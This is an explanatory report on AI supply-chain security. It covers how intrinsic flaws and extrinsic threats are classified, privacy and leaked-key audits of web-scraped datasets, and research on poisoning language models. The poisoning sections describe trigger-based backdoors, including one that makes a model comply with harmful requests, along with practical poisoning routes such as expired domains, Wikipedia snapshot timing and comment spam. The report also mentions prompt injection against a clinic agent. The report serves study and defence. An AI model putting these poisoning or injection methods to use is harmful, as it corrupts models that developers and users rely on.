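# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Security in the AI Supply Chain: Data, Models, Algorithms and Applications

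## The four stages and the line between intrinsic and extrinsic

The AI supply chain is the set of organisations, components and steps that take an AI product from data collection to use. It has four stages: data, models, algorithms and applications. Few products come from a single organisation. A company that sells an AI assistant has often downloaded a model that somebody else trained on text that many strangers wrote, and runs it with free software that volunteers maintain.

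Security can fail at each stage because of an intrinsic flaw or an extrinsic threat. An intrinsic flaw is a weakness that comes from how a component was made, and it exists even if nobody attacks. An extrinsic threat is a deliberate act from outside the component, such as tampering, theft or poisoning (placing material in training data to change what a model learns). The supplier has to make the component differently to remove a flaw, whereas stopping a threat requires keeping attackers out, or at least noticing that they got in. Researchers and standards bodies draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic in different places, so an event classed as "intrinsic" in one publication may be classed as something else in another.

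### From scraped text to a clinic's screen

An imaginary clinic with six doctors receives letters from hospital specialists every day, many of them three pages long. It buys an AI assistant that summarises each letter in five lines. The clinic and its suppliers divide the work in a typical way.

Two suppliers provide the data as text files. A data company runs a program that copies text from billions of public web pages, removes duplicates and obvious rubbish, and packs the rest into a dataset. A hospital group provides a smaller, more sensitive dataset of forty thousand old specialist letters without the patients' names, each with a doctor's summary. Nobody at the data company has read more than a small fraction of the text it supplies.

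A model developer uses these files to make a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this with new text an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. The developer then uploads the file of weights to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people download models and datasets.

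That file can contain things its recipient would not want. Training can leave recoverable pieces of the original text in the weights, which researchers call memorisation. The weights can also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the clinic's case, the model might summarise letters correctly but leave out the drug dose whenever a letter mentions a certain laboratory. It would pass ordinary testing because the test letters would not mention that laboratory.

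The algorithm stage consists of the procedures that train, compress or run a model, together with the software that implements them. Part of this stage comes before the model stage, because the training program produces the model's weights. In our example, a small software company wants to sell the assistant to clinics, but the developer's model is too big for a clinic's computer. The company therefore trains a much smaller model on the big model's outputs until the two write similar summaries, a procedure called distillation. It then picks a free program to run the small model. That program has forty dependencies, which are other software packages it needs, and these are usually installed automatically without the company choosing them. The next stage receives a working model and the software that runs it.

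At the application stage, the same company adds a login page, a connection to the clinic's patient records and a screen for the summaries. A year later, it lets the assistant book follow-up appointments requested in the letters. This makes the assistant an agent, a model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps. The letters come from outside the clinic, so a stranger could hide instructions in one that the model then follows. This attack, called prompt injection, could now change the appointment book as well as spoil a summary.

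The clinic receives a web address and a password. It has a contract with the software company but with no one earlier in the supply chain. Each recipient can inspect what it receives but can seldom see how its supplier made it. For example, the weights file comes without the billions of pages used in training, and the small model without a list of everything the big one had learned.

### Confidentiality, integrity and privacy

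Confidentiality means that information is available only to those authorised to have it. The clinic would lose confidentiality if a stranger got hold of its letters. The software company would lose it if a rival copied its distilled model, even if no patient were involved.

Integrity means that data, models and behaviour are correct and free of improper changes. If a letter advises the doctor to stop a blood thinner and the summary recommends starting it, integrity has failed, whether an intruder edited the letter or the model made a mistake. Availability, the third classical goal of computer security, means that a system works when people need it.

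Privacy means that others use information about people only in ways those people can accept or the law allows. It is easy to confuse with confidentiality because leaking a medical letter violates both, but privacy can be violated even when the information was never secret. Suppose one of the clinic's patients runs a race for a multiple sclerosis charity, and the local newspaper prints her name with a photograph of her at the finish in the charity's shirt. A scraping program copies the photograph and caption, a developer trains a model on them, and an insurer's application, given her name, estimates that she probably has the disease. Confidentiality held throughout, because anyone was allowed to see the photograph. Using it this way still violated her privacy, because she agreed to appear in a newspaper but never agreed to a guess about her health that raises her premium.

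Something close to this has been done with real data. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Robin Staab and colleagues on real Reddit profiles. Language models inferred people's location, income and sex from what they had written, with high accuracy.

Some official lists also separate the two properties. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has one entry for collecting data without consent or using it improperly and another for data leakage. Other authors merge the two properties. Yao and colleagues, discussing how language models can help security, use "privacy" to mean keeping code or data confidential, so the runner's photograph would raise no privacy question under their usage.

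### Where others have drawn the line

*AI Security*, a book chapter by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) with Fang Binxing as last author, defines "intrinsic" most widely. It divides an AI system into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation, and calls a vulnerability in any of these parts "AI intrinsic security". The definition does not depend on the attacker. It contrasts intrinsic security with the use of AI to secure other systems, which the previous chapter covers, so nearly every weakness in the clinic's assistant counts as intrinsic.

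TC260 drew a narrower line in September 2024, between risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application. The inherent risks fall into three groups. Risks from models and algorithms include bias, false output and the theft of parameters. Risks from data include poisoning, careless labelling and leakage. Risks from AI systems include defects in toolkits, attacks on computing infrastructure, and "supply chain security", by which the committee chiefly means foreign export restrictions that cut off chips, software and tools. Application risks arise when people use the product, such as when an employee types business secrets into a chatbot, criminals automate their attacks, or fabricated images get past a face-recognition check.

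The committee's inherent class includes deliberate acts, including poisoning training data, injecting backdoors, and adversarial attacks, in which an attacker crafts an input that a model will get wrong. In this scheme, a risk is inherent because of where it is located, regardless of who put it there.

Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added a third class, derivative risks, which are effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and amplified bias as examples. The classification of poisoning changed little. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among version 2.0's technical issues and poisoning among its data risks,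 both separate from application security. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, though they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They also highlight the framework's warning that a defect in an open base model can spread to everything people build on that model.

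The current text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). It keeps the three classes and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents, on the grounds that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. English translations of the first class vary. The Chinese word is *neisheng*, "arising from within", which the committee translates as "inherent" and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) translates as "endogenous". The terms are also used well beyond standards committees. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, President Xi Jinping asked in July 2026 for close attention to "intrinsic and derivative risks".

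*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey from China Telecom's AI institute, TeleAI, uses similar terms for a different distinction. It sorts more than 300 references into three categories, starting with the AI system and moving outward. Intrinsic security covers properties that can be assessed mainly at the level of the system: resistance to crafted inputs, stability under unfamiliar conditions, truthful output, and how far anyone can inspect its workings. Derivative security covers harms that appear when models, data, users and surroundings interact. Ethical security, the outermost category, covers rights, legal duties and accountability.

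Jiang and colleagues classify privacy risks under derivative security "even when their causal mechanisms may originate in training data or model parameters". They do so because privacy matters to governance through the harm done to people outside the system. This is sensible for a regulator, who has to decide who owes what to a patient whose address leaked. But it is a poor guide for the engineer who must stop the leak, since the address is stored in the model's weights and the remedy is to train differently. The survey also applies the criterion unevenly, because it classifies false output as intrinsic even though a false diagnosis also harms someone outside the system.

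Yao and colleagues collected 281 papers on language models and security, 144 of them on vulnerabilities and defences. They separate vulnerabilities inherent to AI models from all others. Inherent vulnerabilities stem from "the very nature and architecture" of a language model and include poisoning, backdoors, the extraction of training data, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. The others are less closely connected to the model's internal mechanisms. They are flaws that let an intruder run code on a server, side channels (indirect leaks through surrounding parts such as output filters), and vulnerable components from third parties.

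The survey's introduction gives prompt injection as an example of a non-inherent risk, but its main text lists it as inherent. This looks like a slip, though either label is defensible, because the hidden instruction comes from outside the model and the tendency to follow it comes from the model itself.

### One poisoned dataset, sorted four ways

Suppose someone writes several hundred fake specialist letters, each with a fake summary, and posts them on public web pages, hoping the data company will collect them. Whenever a letter mentions a certain laboratory, its summary omits the drug dose. The data company collects the pages, the developer trains the model on them, and the model acquires the backdoor described earlier.

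Gu and colleagues would treat this as an intrinsic matter, because the data is part of the system and was vulnerable. TC260 would classify the dataset as an inherent risk from data and the resulting backdoor as an inherent risk from models and algorithms. Once the software company builds on the developer's model, however, the case also falls under security flaws that spread through model reuse, which TC260 lists as an application risk. Jiang and colleagues count triggers implanted during training as adversarial attacks, and therefore as an intrinsic security issue.

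A poisoned dataset that a developer gets from a third party fits two categories in Yao and colleagues' classification. They treat poisoning as an inherent vulnerability, but they list third-party datasets among supply-chain vulnerabilities, which they treat as non-inherent. The dataset's category therefore depends on whether one looks at what it does to the model or at how the developer got it.

The disagreement also arises without poisoning, when a model repeats to a user a patient's address that it memorised from its training text.

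| Scheme | What decides the class | The poisoned dataset | The memorised address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whether the weakness is in a part of the AI system | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| TC260 | Whether the risk lies in the technology or arises in its use | Inherent; an application risk once others reuse the model | Inherent as data leakage; an application risk as generated content |
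| Jiang and colleagues | Where the harm appears | Intrinsic | Derivative |
| Yao and colleagues | Whether the weakness belongs to the nature of a language model | Inherent as poisoning; non-inherent as a third-party dataset | Inherent |

All four have an "inside" class that covers the poisoned dataset, although someone had to create it deliberately. Three of them also have an inside class that covers the memorised address, which involved no such intent. So none of them separates a weakness from somebody's use of it, and a buyer in a supply chain needs that distinction. The clinic wants to know whether its assistant is dangerous by construction or somebody tampered with it, because it would complain to different people in each case.

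### Taking the attacker away

A plainer test is whether the weakness would remain if there were no attacker. If so, it is intrinsic; otherwise, it is extrinsic. The rest of this report uses the terms this way.

The test is applied by removing the attacker from the component's whole history, not only from the present. A backdoor stays in the weights after the attacker is gone, but it would not exist if the attacker had never acted, so it is extrinsic. The memorised address is intrinsic because it got into the model through ordinary scraping and training, which would have happened without an attacker.

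"Outside" means outside the component, not outside the organisation that owns it. If an employee of the hospital group falsifies letters out of spite, the act is still extrinsic. If a tired doctor writes a wrong summary for one of the forty thousand training letters, the error is an intrinsic flaw of the dataset, because nobody has attacked it. A maker who secretly builds in a way to gain access later counts here as an attacker on the customers.

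Most attacks need a flaw as well as an attacker, so the labels require some care. In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, Wu (2022) attributes most security threats to an external cause, the human attack, combined with an internal one, the weakness in the target, and adds that "external factors can only operate through internal factors". In the clinic's poisoned dataset, the external cause is the person who wrote the false letters. There are at least three internal causes: the scraping program accepts pages from anybody, the training procedure learns from false letters as readily as from true ones, and neither the data company nor the developer checked. Removing the person, or repairing enough of those weaknesses, would keep the drug doses in the clinic's summaries.

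For this reason the labels apply to causes. A single label for the whole incident would overlook either the data company's responsibility or the culprit's. This view also makes sense of the double answer that Yao and colleagues give on prompt injection, since the attack combines an extrinsic cause, the hidden instruction, with an intrinsic one, the model's failure to tell content from instructions. An attack may have more than two causes. Their survey cites tests by Tong Liu and colleagues on 51 applications built around language models. Seventeen had vulnerabilities, and 16 of those allowed an attacker to run code on the application's server through prompt injection. Such an attack requires a malicious prompt, a model that follows it, and an application that executes the model's output, and the last two remain even when the attacker is gone.

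A flaw can do harm without an attacker, as when the assistant shows a doctor the address of a patient other than the one they asked about. An attack is much harder without a flaw to exploit, but still possible. An employee authorised to open the weights file can copy it onto a memory stick, and a rival who buys ordinary customer access to a model can distil it from its answers. In both cases the component worked as its makers intended, although one could argue that the hiring or the terms of sale were flawed.

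### Why some intrinsic flaws will always remain

Even if attackers mostly work through flaws, Wu argues that removing flaws can't rule out threats altogether. That would require removing every internal weakness, which he considers impossible in both theory and engineering practice. He is writing about computing in general, and his term "endogenous" again translates *neisheng*.

Wu's argument is partly philosophical. He borrows from Hegel the idea that everything contains contradictions, and holds that any hardware, software or algorithm has side effects beyond its intended function, some of which can be abused. One of his examples is data analysis, which discovers unknown patterns in samples and for the same reason gives wrong results when somebody deliberately pollutes the samples. The example is more convincing than the general principle, because a drawback is not necessarily a security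 hole. But a procedure that is useful only because it learns from new data will also learn from bad data, and removing that ability would make the procedure useless.

The rest is empirical and carries more weight. Systems with more code and greater complexity tend to have more vulnerabilities. No existing method can check complex code completely, so the timing of a flaw's discovery is largely accidental, and a system that seems safe today may not seem so tomorrow. Products pass through ever longer chains of design, tools, production and support, and somebody could insert a backdoor at any link. Wu judges that no single country can control all those links. Adding protective software doesn't solve the problem, because that software has flaws of its own.

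Any large system very probably contains some unknown flaw at any given time, but that doesn't mean that any particular flaw is beyond repair or that repair is wasted effort. For example, the hospital group can remove addresses from its letters, and the software company can do without half of its forty dependencies. Wu's widest sense of "endogenous" also includes deliberate backdoors, which are extrinsic under the test of the absent attacker. His conclusion that nobody can eliminate endogenous problems is therefore partly about flaws and partly about how many people have access to a modern product before it reaches the buyer.

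Wu proposes building systems that tolerate flaws they cannot get rid of. Several differently built programs perform the same task on the same input, a comparison step adopts the answer most of them agree on, and the system keeps changing which programs take part. Comparing the answers of different programs goes back to flight controllers of the 1970s and rests on the observation that people who do the same job independently seldom make the same mistake. The programs keep changing because an attacker can study a fixed set, and an attack that has worked once against it will work again. An attacker then has to make several unlike programs fail in the same way at the same moment, which Wu considers extremely improbable.

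Majority voting depends on the programs being independent, and AI supply chains are weak on this point. The clinic could run three summarising models from three developers and take the majority's version. But if all three had trained on the same scraped web pages, the false letters would have been in all of their training data, and all three summaries would omit the dose.

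## Data: personal details and passwords in web-scraped training sets

Real datasets are built much as the imaginary data company built its own, by copying billions of web pages that hardly anyone on the staff has read. A few researchers have searched these datasets and found passports, CVs and working passwords. Some of the documents may have reached the web through theft, but the flaw is intrinsic because a scraper that doesn't distinguish passports from holiday photographs would collect such things even if nothing had been stolen.

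### How CommonPool came about

CommonPool is a set of 12.8 billion captioned images, released in April 2023 for research on models that connect pictures with text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how its makers built it. They started with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies the web, and used its snapshots from 2014 to 2022. From each archived page they took the image addresses and, for captions, the alt text, a short description that site owners attach for people who cannot see the picture. They then downloaded 16.8 billion images, discarded those that automatic filters flagged as indecent, marked the faces with a detection program and removed duplicates.

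CommonPool is a table in which each row holds an image's web address, its caption, and details such as its size and the position of any detected face. The table does not contain the images, so each user must scrape them from the web again, using a script that downloads whatever is at each address. The model hub Hugging Face has counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets. The makers intended CommonPool for academic research, but the table's licence allows commercial use. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which products, if any, were trained on CommonPool. LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, was used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

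### What one row in a thousand contained

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the small edition of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million rows, or a thousandth of the full dataset. Because this was still too much to inspect by eye, they used text-recognition software to extract words from the images, ran Microsoft's Presidio program over those words and the captions to flag possible personal details, and searched for keywords. They then checked the flagged images by eye, because Presidio often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

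The audit found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The audit gives no total for identity documents, so it doesn't show how common they are.

The auditors did count CVs, and matched 168 of them to people they found online. A keyword search turned up 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible CVs that were not obviously fake. The auditors then searched for each person and counted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page agreed with the CV on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Of the 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address, and some listed religion, disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's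 children.

The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 CVs in the sample suggest about 168,000 in the whole. Another random sample would have given a slightly different count. For rare items, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here 13. The auditors' 95% interval, 136,000 to 200,000, allows about two and a half times that variation on either side, somewhat more than usual because they were making several estimates at once. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples. CVs that the keyword search missed, or whose owners have no public profile, would add to the total, so Hong and colleagues treat 136,000 as a minimum.

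The auditors checked the face blurring on a separate random sample of 100,000 images. CommonPool's own detector, SCRFD, had found no face in 1,445 images where Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found at least one. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. Scaling up from 854 in 100,000 gives an estimate of about 109 million images in CommonPool with a human face that the blurring missed completely, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This too is a minimum, because it excludes faces that both programs missed.

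Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images also contained a name. At that rate, the full dataset would have more than six million images with both an unblurred face and a name.

### Why the protections missed so much

CommonPool's developers knew from their own tests that their face detector found 90.5% of faces, against 93.8% for Rekognition. The datasheet in *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, warns that face detection could fail and that captions probably contain names. The download script blurs detected faces by default, but users can switch this off. The dataset's table also lists the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to collect faces.

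Even if a portrait on a CV is perfectly blurred, the name, telephone number and street are still visible. EU regulators adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to a summary by Iceland's Data Protection Authority, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. A blurred face above a caption with the person's name would be unlikely to pass this test.

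The text filters missed personal details because they screened captions only for indecent content, so a CV would pass. According to Hong and colleagues, the dataset's makers ran no tool to remove email addresses or social security numbers. The download script also extracts and stores the metadata that cameras write into image files, which the filters did not cover. In a sample of 5,000 images whose metadata included location data, 28.6% had precise coordinates.

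A better filter would help, but in a dataset this large even a low error rate leaves many documents behind. Suppose that one image in a thousand shows an identity document, and that a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless images. CommonPool would then contain 12.8 million documents, and the filter would miss 128,000 of them. It would also flag about 128 million harmless images, so only one flagged image in eleven would show a document. The makers could delete everything flagged and lose about 1% of the dataset. Checking the flagged images by hand first, at five seconds each, would take one person nearly a hundred working years and would not find the 128,000 documents the filter missed.

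Filters have improved since 2023. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a language model that masks personal information in its training data and distinguishes a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. The company later released a public version. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that this version recognises eight kinds of data, including passwords, but struggles with languages other than English and is not guaranteed to anonymise data well enough to meet legal requirements. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, which is feasible for a hospital group's forty thousand letters but not for a web crawl.

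### Working access keys in Common Crawl

Common Crawl, the web archive behind CommonPool, also contains secrets that belong to companies. Many online services identify a customer's software by an API key, a long string that works like a password between programs. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of Common Crawl's December 2024 snapshot, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. The security company Truffle Security used twenty servers to scan the snapshot's 90,000 files with TruffleHog, its program for finding secrets. TruffleHog tried each string that looked like a key on the relevant service, and the study counted only the strings that the service accepted.

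The search found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or roughly one page in a thousand. Pages far outnumber secrets because 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and one Walk Score key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The title mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, because DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl. However, Truffle Security searched the public archive and not DeepSeek's own files, which the developer may have filtered.

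Most of these keys probably got there because developers wrote them straight into the code of web pages, a common mistake. A browser has to receive a page's code to display it, so every visitor can read that code. A shop that wants its sign-up form to add customers to a mailing list should instead keep the mailing service's key on its own server, which can pass on the addresses. Nearly 1,500 keys for the mailing service Mailchimp were exposed in this way, and a thief could use one to send fraudulent messages in a company's name or steal its data. One page contained 17 working addresses for posting into a company's Slack channels.

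The keys were therefore already public on the websites before Common Crawl copied them, and Leon does not blame the archive for copying them. But the archive makes the keys easier to find, since a thief can search one collection instead of millions of sites. Truffle Security could not realistically explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, so it went to the services whose customers were most affected and helped them revoke or replace several thousand keys. Revoking a key makes it useless in every copy of the archive, but there is no comparable remedy for personal details such as a face or a date of birth.

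Leon also suspects that training on millions of examples from these pages makes models more likely to recommend writing keys directly into code, a bad practice that Truffle Security had earlier noticed in language models' advice to programmers. The search doesn't prove this, and Leon points out that later training and the wording of the question also affect the answer.

### Wrong answers in the test sets

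Learning bad practice from other people's mistakes is an integrity problem that can arise without an attacker. Labels, the answers that people or programs attach to examples, can also be wrong without an attacker, like the tired doctor's summary in the hospital group's dataset. Such errors also occur in test sets, the collections of questions and answers that developers use to measure a finished model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) examined ten widely used test sets, using an algorithm to pick out labels that were probably wrong and people to check them. It estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

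At an error rate of 3.3%, a test set with 10,000 questions has 330 wrong answers in its key. A model that got every question right would score 96.7%, and a model that scored 98% would have to share some of the key's mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues worried that developers might pick the wrong model as a result, although the ranking of models on these benchmarks did not change when they removed or corrected the errors. The errors mainly distorted the scores, which measured agreement with the labels rather than correctness. The error rate is for the test sets as they stood in 2021.

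### Whether collecting public data can be misuse

Dataset makers do not deny that their collections include personal information. The *DataComp* datasheet calls the presence of sensitive data "highly likely" at this scale. It also notes that the images and captions were already on the public internet, and lists filters and blurring as measures against making sensitive content more accessible. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team went further and said the website hosting them was responsible, because the dataset's makers were "not hosting any of these images".

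That reply is partly right, since removing a row from the table would leave the records on the web, but few people would have found them there. Privacy scholars call the protection people get from information being scattered and hard to find "practical obscurity", and a dataset that gathers billions of items removes it. Many of the CVs were also online before 2022, when their owners were looking for work and could hardly have foreseen a training set. Like the runner in the newspaper photograph, they had agreed to a different use of their information.

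OpenAI has defended its scraping by claiming implied consent. Four Canadian regulators rejected this defence in May 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose first phase of training drew more than 99% of its data from publicly accessible sources. All four found the collection too broad. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices also found that people could not reasonably have expected their posts to train a model, so OpenAI had no valid consent. Information that is "publicly available" can be exempt from the need for consent, but Canadian regulations define the term narrowly, and being publicly accessible is not enough to meet the definition.

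OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but by then it had retired both models and adopted its new filter. The federal office considered the matter conditionally resolved, but British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their laws still require consent that OpenAI has no way to obtain.

European data protection law has no general exemption for public data. Under the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a company may scrape personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The draft recommends excluding certain sites and categories of data before collection and filtering again afterwards. Health data and other special categories need a further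 legal ground, with some allowance for small amounts collected by accident despite precautions. According to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a developer who takes over a finished dataset still has these duties, because the scraper and the developer are each responsible for their own processing.

National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that companies may not know enough to exclude categories of data before collection, as the draft would have them do, because they can learn what they have scraped only afterwards. The CommonPool audit supports this objection, since confirming 168 CVs in a thousandth of the dataset took several rounds of manual inspection. It could equally support the stricter conclusion that nobody should distribute a collection whose contents they cannot know. The board took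 comments until 30 October 2026, and the US privacy group EPIC urged it to go further.

### Why deletion at the source leaves copies in place

Someone who finds their CV in CommonPool can ask the website hosting it to take it down. Anyone who runs the download script after the CV is removed will get an error for that row of the table. People who ran it earlier still have the image on their disks and get no notice that the original is gone. The caption also stays in the table.

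Every image in CommonPool, a web-scraped dataset, was downloadable in March 2023, but when Hong and colleagues tried a sample of the addresses two years later, 21.4% failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in another 19% of them the server refused access. One site that now shows a login page accounts for 0.4% of the dataset, or about 50 million images. People who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have pictures that the site no longer shows to the public, whether its owner added the login before or after the original scrape.

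Copies of the original may also exist elsewhere online. The auditors traced one social security number to a military document on a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool had taken the image from a different hosting site, so deleting the post would not have removed that copy. Web archives can also hold older copies. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted, in discussing the exposed keys, that Common Crawl keeps its past snapshots.

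Correcting the dataset has the same limit. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and published a version without the detected links in August 2024. The new version protects new users, but it cannot delete images that earlier users had already downloaded. Hugging Face offers a tool that lets people find and remove their information from CommonPool, but they first have to suspect that it is there.

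A developer's own copies can last for years. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) states that OpenAI has kept the datasets containing Canadians' information and continues to train models on them. Deleting an item from those datasets would not change a model that had already learned from it, and such a model can sometimes reproduce its training text. OpenAI told the regulators that removing specific information from a trained model is not currently feasible. Instead, when a person asks for removal, OpenAI blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training. It does so only after verifying that the information is about that person, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.

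## Data: how few poisoned documents change a model

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into a training set, and a scraper that collects passports undetected will also collect deliberate fakes. Researchers had usually assumed that to poison a model through web text, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much. But in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model of any size they tested.

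### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one), a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's text. To test whether more clean text would dilute the poison, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. Because chance affects every training run, they trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for 72 in all.

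Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. Other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

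The team gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so it is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by then. After training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, whereas 100 documents did not reliably backdoor any of them. With 250 documents, the rise was about 240 in the smallest model and 400 or more in the others. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

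The team then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose makers publish its intermediate versions. They resumed its training from the halfway point on data that included examples teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

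The same held for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, selected set of examples. The poison taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service gave the same result. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly different, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

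### A fixed count is a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the number of tokens in each model's training text gives the poisoned share. The table also shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to stay constant, either at the smallest model's level or at the 0.1% used in an earlier experiment.

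| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

One person can write 250 documents, but 155,000 would take a much larger operation and would be easier to notice. Poisoned documents also become harder for a defender to find as the training data grows. Someone checking random 1,680-token passages from the largest model's data would have to read about 620,000, on average, to find a poisoned one.

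Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model not to answer the trigger with gibberish.

Anthropic considers the result less useful to attackers than it may seem, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into a particular developer's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer.

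### Routes into web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to get that guarantee. The first is to buy expired domains. Many image datasets, including CommonPool, are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new pictures with the old captions. For $60 a year, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images. In a test on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images changed how a model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

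The second route was Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order on a published schedule. A false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot after volunteers had removed it from the site. The team made no edits themselves. They estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, though blocks and limits on editing would lower that figure in practice.

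The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing hashes, short fingerprints of each image that let downloaders reject changed images. Checking these hashes stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators corrected it. The team estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

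Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no moderators. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on someone else's page would reach a training set. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The team inserted comments into saved copies of pages, and the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of them. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could achieve. Advertisements did not work because the crawler never saved their text.

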